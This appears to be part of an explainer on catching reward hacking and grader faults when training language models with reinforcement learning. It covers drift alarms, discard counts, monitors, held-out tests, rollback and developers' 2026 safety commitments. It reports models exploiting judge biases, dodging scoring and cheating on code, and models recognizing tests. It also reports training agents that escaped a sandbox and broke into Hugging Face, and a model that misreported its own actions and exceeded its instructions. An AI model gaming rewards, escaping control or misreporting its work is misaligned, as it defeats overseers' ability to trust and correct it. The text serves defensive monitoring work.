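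The change also has to be one the grader might react to. If a grader penalizes only admissions of guessing, rewording a chain of thought that contains none won't reveal the penalty, so the test should insert some admissions.

The same method can test the answer itself. Rewriting a right answer in an equivalent form should leave its score unchanged. But in one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of a maths checker's failures on rewrites it was supposed to handle. In another study, a model had learned to score highly with a reward model that grades reasoning steps, and 43% of its gain in reward vanished when researchers rephrased its responses.

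Engineers can also make a change that should affect the reward. For example, replacing a right answer with a wrong one should lower the final reward. Running one such pair of answers through the complete reward code before training would have exposed the reversed sign at OpenAI in 2019.

### What is missing?

Every attempt should be scored, waiting for a score, or discarded for a recorded reason. Engineers can check that the counts of these outcomes add up to the number of attempts. They should count discards separately by reason, such as invalid tool calls, crashes and answers that ran too long. Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol also includes the rate of invalid responses, which matters because software may record a grader's unreadable verdict as a zero.

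The counts are most useful when broken down by type of task, as these invented figures show.

| Discarded attempts | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 easy tasks | 160 (2%) | 100 (1.25%) |
| 2,000 hard tasks | 240 (12%) | 300 (15%) |
| All 10,000 tasks | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) |

The overall share hasn't changed, but the later version avoids being scored on more hard tasks, as Cursor's model did with its broken tool calls. If the later version succeeds on 60% of the scored hard tasks, the missing results mean its success rate on all hard tasks could be anywhere from 51% to 66%.

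These counts don't include attempts the learner never makes. A count of discarded edits would not show that Cursor's model had begun asking questions instead of editing, and a police log omits crimes that the police never discovered. To learn about such cases, the operator has to sample some of them deliberately, for example by patrolling a few areas at random, or use another source, such as the health survey in the Oakland study.

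### Is behaviour drifting?

Engineers can record how often the learner takes particular actions, such as editing code, refusing a request or ending a conversation. Jackson and colleagues caught the falling edit rate at Cursor through monitoring of this kind. They don't describe their alarm, but a standard choice for slow changes is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up small departures from a normal rate until the total is too large to be chance. For a falling rate, the rule is

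$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + r_0 - r_t - k)$$

where r₀ is the normal rate, r_t is the rate for the latest version, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The alarm goes off when C exceeds a limit h.

Suppose a coding assistant normally edits code in 60% of requests, and the company measures 2,400 requests for each version. The standard error of the measured rate is one percentage point. Common settings are half a standard error for k and five standard errors for h, so here k is 0.5 points and h is 5 points. Each new version edits 1% less often than the one before, a decline too small to notice by comparing successive versions. The table leaves out random error.

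| Version | Edit rate | Points below normal | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 58.8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 58.2% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 57.6% | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 57.1% | 2.9 | 6.4 |

The alarm goes off at version 5. If the company releases a version every five hours, that is about a day after the decline began. If the rate held steady, these settings would produce a false alarm about once every 940 versions, or roughly every six months.

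The alarm is much less useful if the company resets the normal rate with every release, because each new rate will already reflect any decline. A change in what users ask for can also trigger the alarm, so engineers should repeat the measurement on a fixed set of requests before they conclude that the model has gotten worse.

Checks have to be frequent. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. The trained models exploited six of the biases, the first after 68 training steps and the last after 478, so a check every 500 steps would have come too late for all six.

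A change detector tracks only the behaviours on its list. Language models that read transcripts can look for others, with mixed results. On artificial examples of cheating by coding agents, showing a model ten transcripts to compare raised its detection score from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Scores for what the survey calls semantic hacks stayed between 0 and 0.4. In another experiment, an auditing agent without information about the judge flagged all six runs in which the model had learned to cheat.

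Researchers with access to a model's internal activity may be able to detect cheating more directly. One team found a pattern of activity that tracked cheating during training, then reduced the advantage of attempts that showed it strongly. The cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the model's success on programming problems rose only from 1.2% to 12%. Gupta and Joshi note that this kind of defence has worked against only one exploit so far.

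### Does success appear elsewhere?

If a model has really improved, it should also do better on a test that doesn't share the training reward's weaknesses. The test needs a different answer key and grader as well as different questions. Engineers can plot the training reward and the test score together and watch the gap between them.

A single early comparison of the training reward with a trusted score can miss a later divergence. In two experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the two measures diverged only after about 250 and 450 steps.

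An average can also hide losses. In a study of three models trained without an answer key, the average first-attempt success rate stayed flat or rose, even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. The average can hold steady despite such losses if the models become more consistent on the problems they can still solve. Engineers can detect the losses by comparing results on each problem before and after training, and by measuring how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. When researchers trained a model on wrong answers it was already prone to give, this second measure fell below its value before training.

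A held-out test can gradually become less independent of training. If developers create training tasks with the same process as their tests, the model may learn to recognize tests and behave differently in them, as Redwood Research warns. Each time developers use the test to choose between versions, they also partly favour versions that benefit from its errors. One solution is to keep a second test unused until the end. Neither test will detect behaviour it doesn't measure, which is why OpenAI's evaluations missed sycophancy in April 2025.

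### Records, stopping rules and rollback

An alarm is much more useful if engineers can identify which training data the fault affected. A *provenance record* stores where each reward came from: the model version, the task, the grader and its settings, the exact input to the grader, its raw verdict and the time. If engineers later discover that a grader was faulty, they can list every episode it scored and check the saved inputs instead of guessing what they were.

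Engineers can also use the record to find how far back to go. Suppose a fault began during a week in which the company released 33 versions. If the fault persisted once it appeared, engineers can test a version in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the start, and repeat. This finds the first faulty version in at most six tests.

If engineers restore the model version from before the fault, they remove what the model learned from the fault, along with everything useful it learned afterwards. They can rescore the old answers with a corrected grader, but those answers may now be stale. They also need to trace any other model that trained on the faulty version's outputs.

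A stopping rule specifies in advance which alarms halt training. Stopping for every alarm would be impractical. If a team watches 20 independent numbers, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per version, a healthy version has an 18% chance of triggering at least one. With a new version every five hours, that means nearly one needless interruption a day. A sensible rule might halt training immediately if a grader receives forbidden text or a right answer scores lower than a wrong one, but require re-scoring a larger sample before stopping for a small drift.

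OpenAI adopted a strict rule for a different danger, harmful actions by models during training. Its agents had escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff must now pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

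The company tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The second result is better evidence because the developers did not know about that incident when they designed the system. Neither result shows how well such monitoring would detect a faulty reward, which can do damage without any single action that looks dangerous.

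### A reporting protocol

Gupta and Joshi end their October 2026 survey with a list of what researchers should report when they train a model with a verifier. Small details can greatly affect results. In one audit, two configurations of the same checking software disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent answers. In another study, changing how the final answer was extracted changed scores on a maths test by up to 10 points.

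| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Name, version and settings; what it judges at a time; the grader used for the final test, listed separately |
| Grader errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training; the pattern of the errors; results of attempts to fool the grader; invalid responses |
| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward; the last version as well as the best; success with one attempt and with several; variation between runs |
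| Evaluation | More than one family of models; comparisons with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; problems newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Training without an answer key | How often the rewards are correct, not only how often the substitute answers are |
| Data | Checked reference answers; examples from other models, selected by their true quality; the grader's verdicts and the code |

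The protocol also advises against using entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, as a sign of healthy training.

Each item in the protocol comes from a fault or confusion in the studies the survey covers, but the survey only proposes the protocol as a whole and doesn't test whether following it prevents failures. The protocol also covers only automatic rewards for language models. An advertiser would need to add an item for how late its labels arrive, and a police department would need to add one for the areas it didn't patrol.

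### What developers said they would do in 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making a *safety case* for a training run, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI said it aspires to the rigour of the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to the later use of a model.

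OpenAI recommends that both people and AI agents review training datasets, and that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought. It also recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, which would protect the evidence after an incident. An alert should be able to pause a run automatically. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, also lists analysis of earlier runs, tests of the checks on past data, and the ability to roll back.

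The guidelines also call for graders that penalize attempts to exploit the training environment. Redwood Research had warned in its article on Anthropic that selecting against the cheating developers observe may push a model towards cheating they miss. A penalty can remove known tricks, but a drop in detected cheating is weak evidence that the model cheats less. To check whether it does, developers would need a second detector whose results don't affect the reward.

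That autumn, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions. According to thezvi's article, the company hoped to start new reinforcement learning runs from the same base model, which would discard the training done on top of it.

Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI also halted training of its most capable models after the September incident, then resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards. Later that month, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and that the company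 measures during training how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organizations examine its work. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will get access to training data, saved versions of models and monitoring systems where their assessments need it, but less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.
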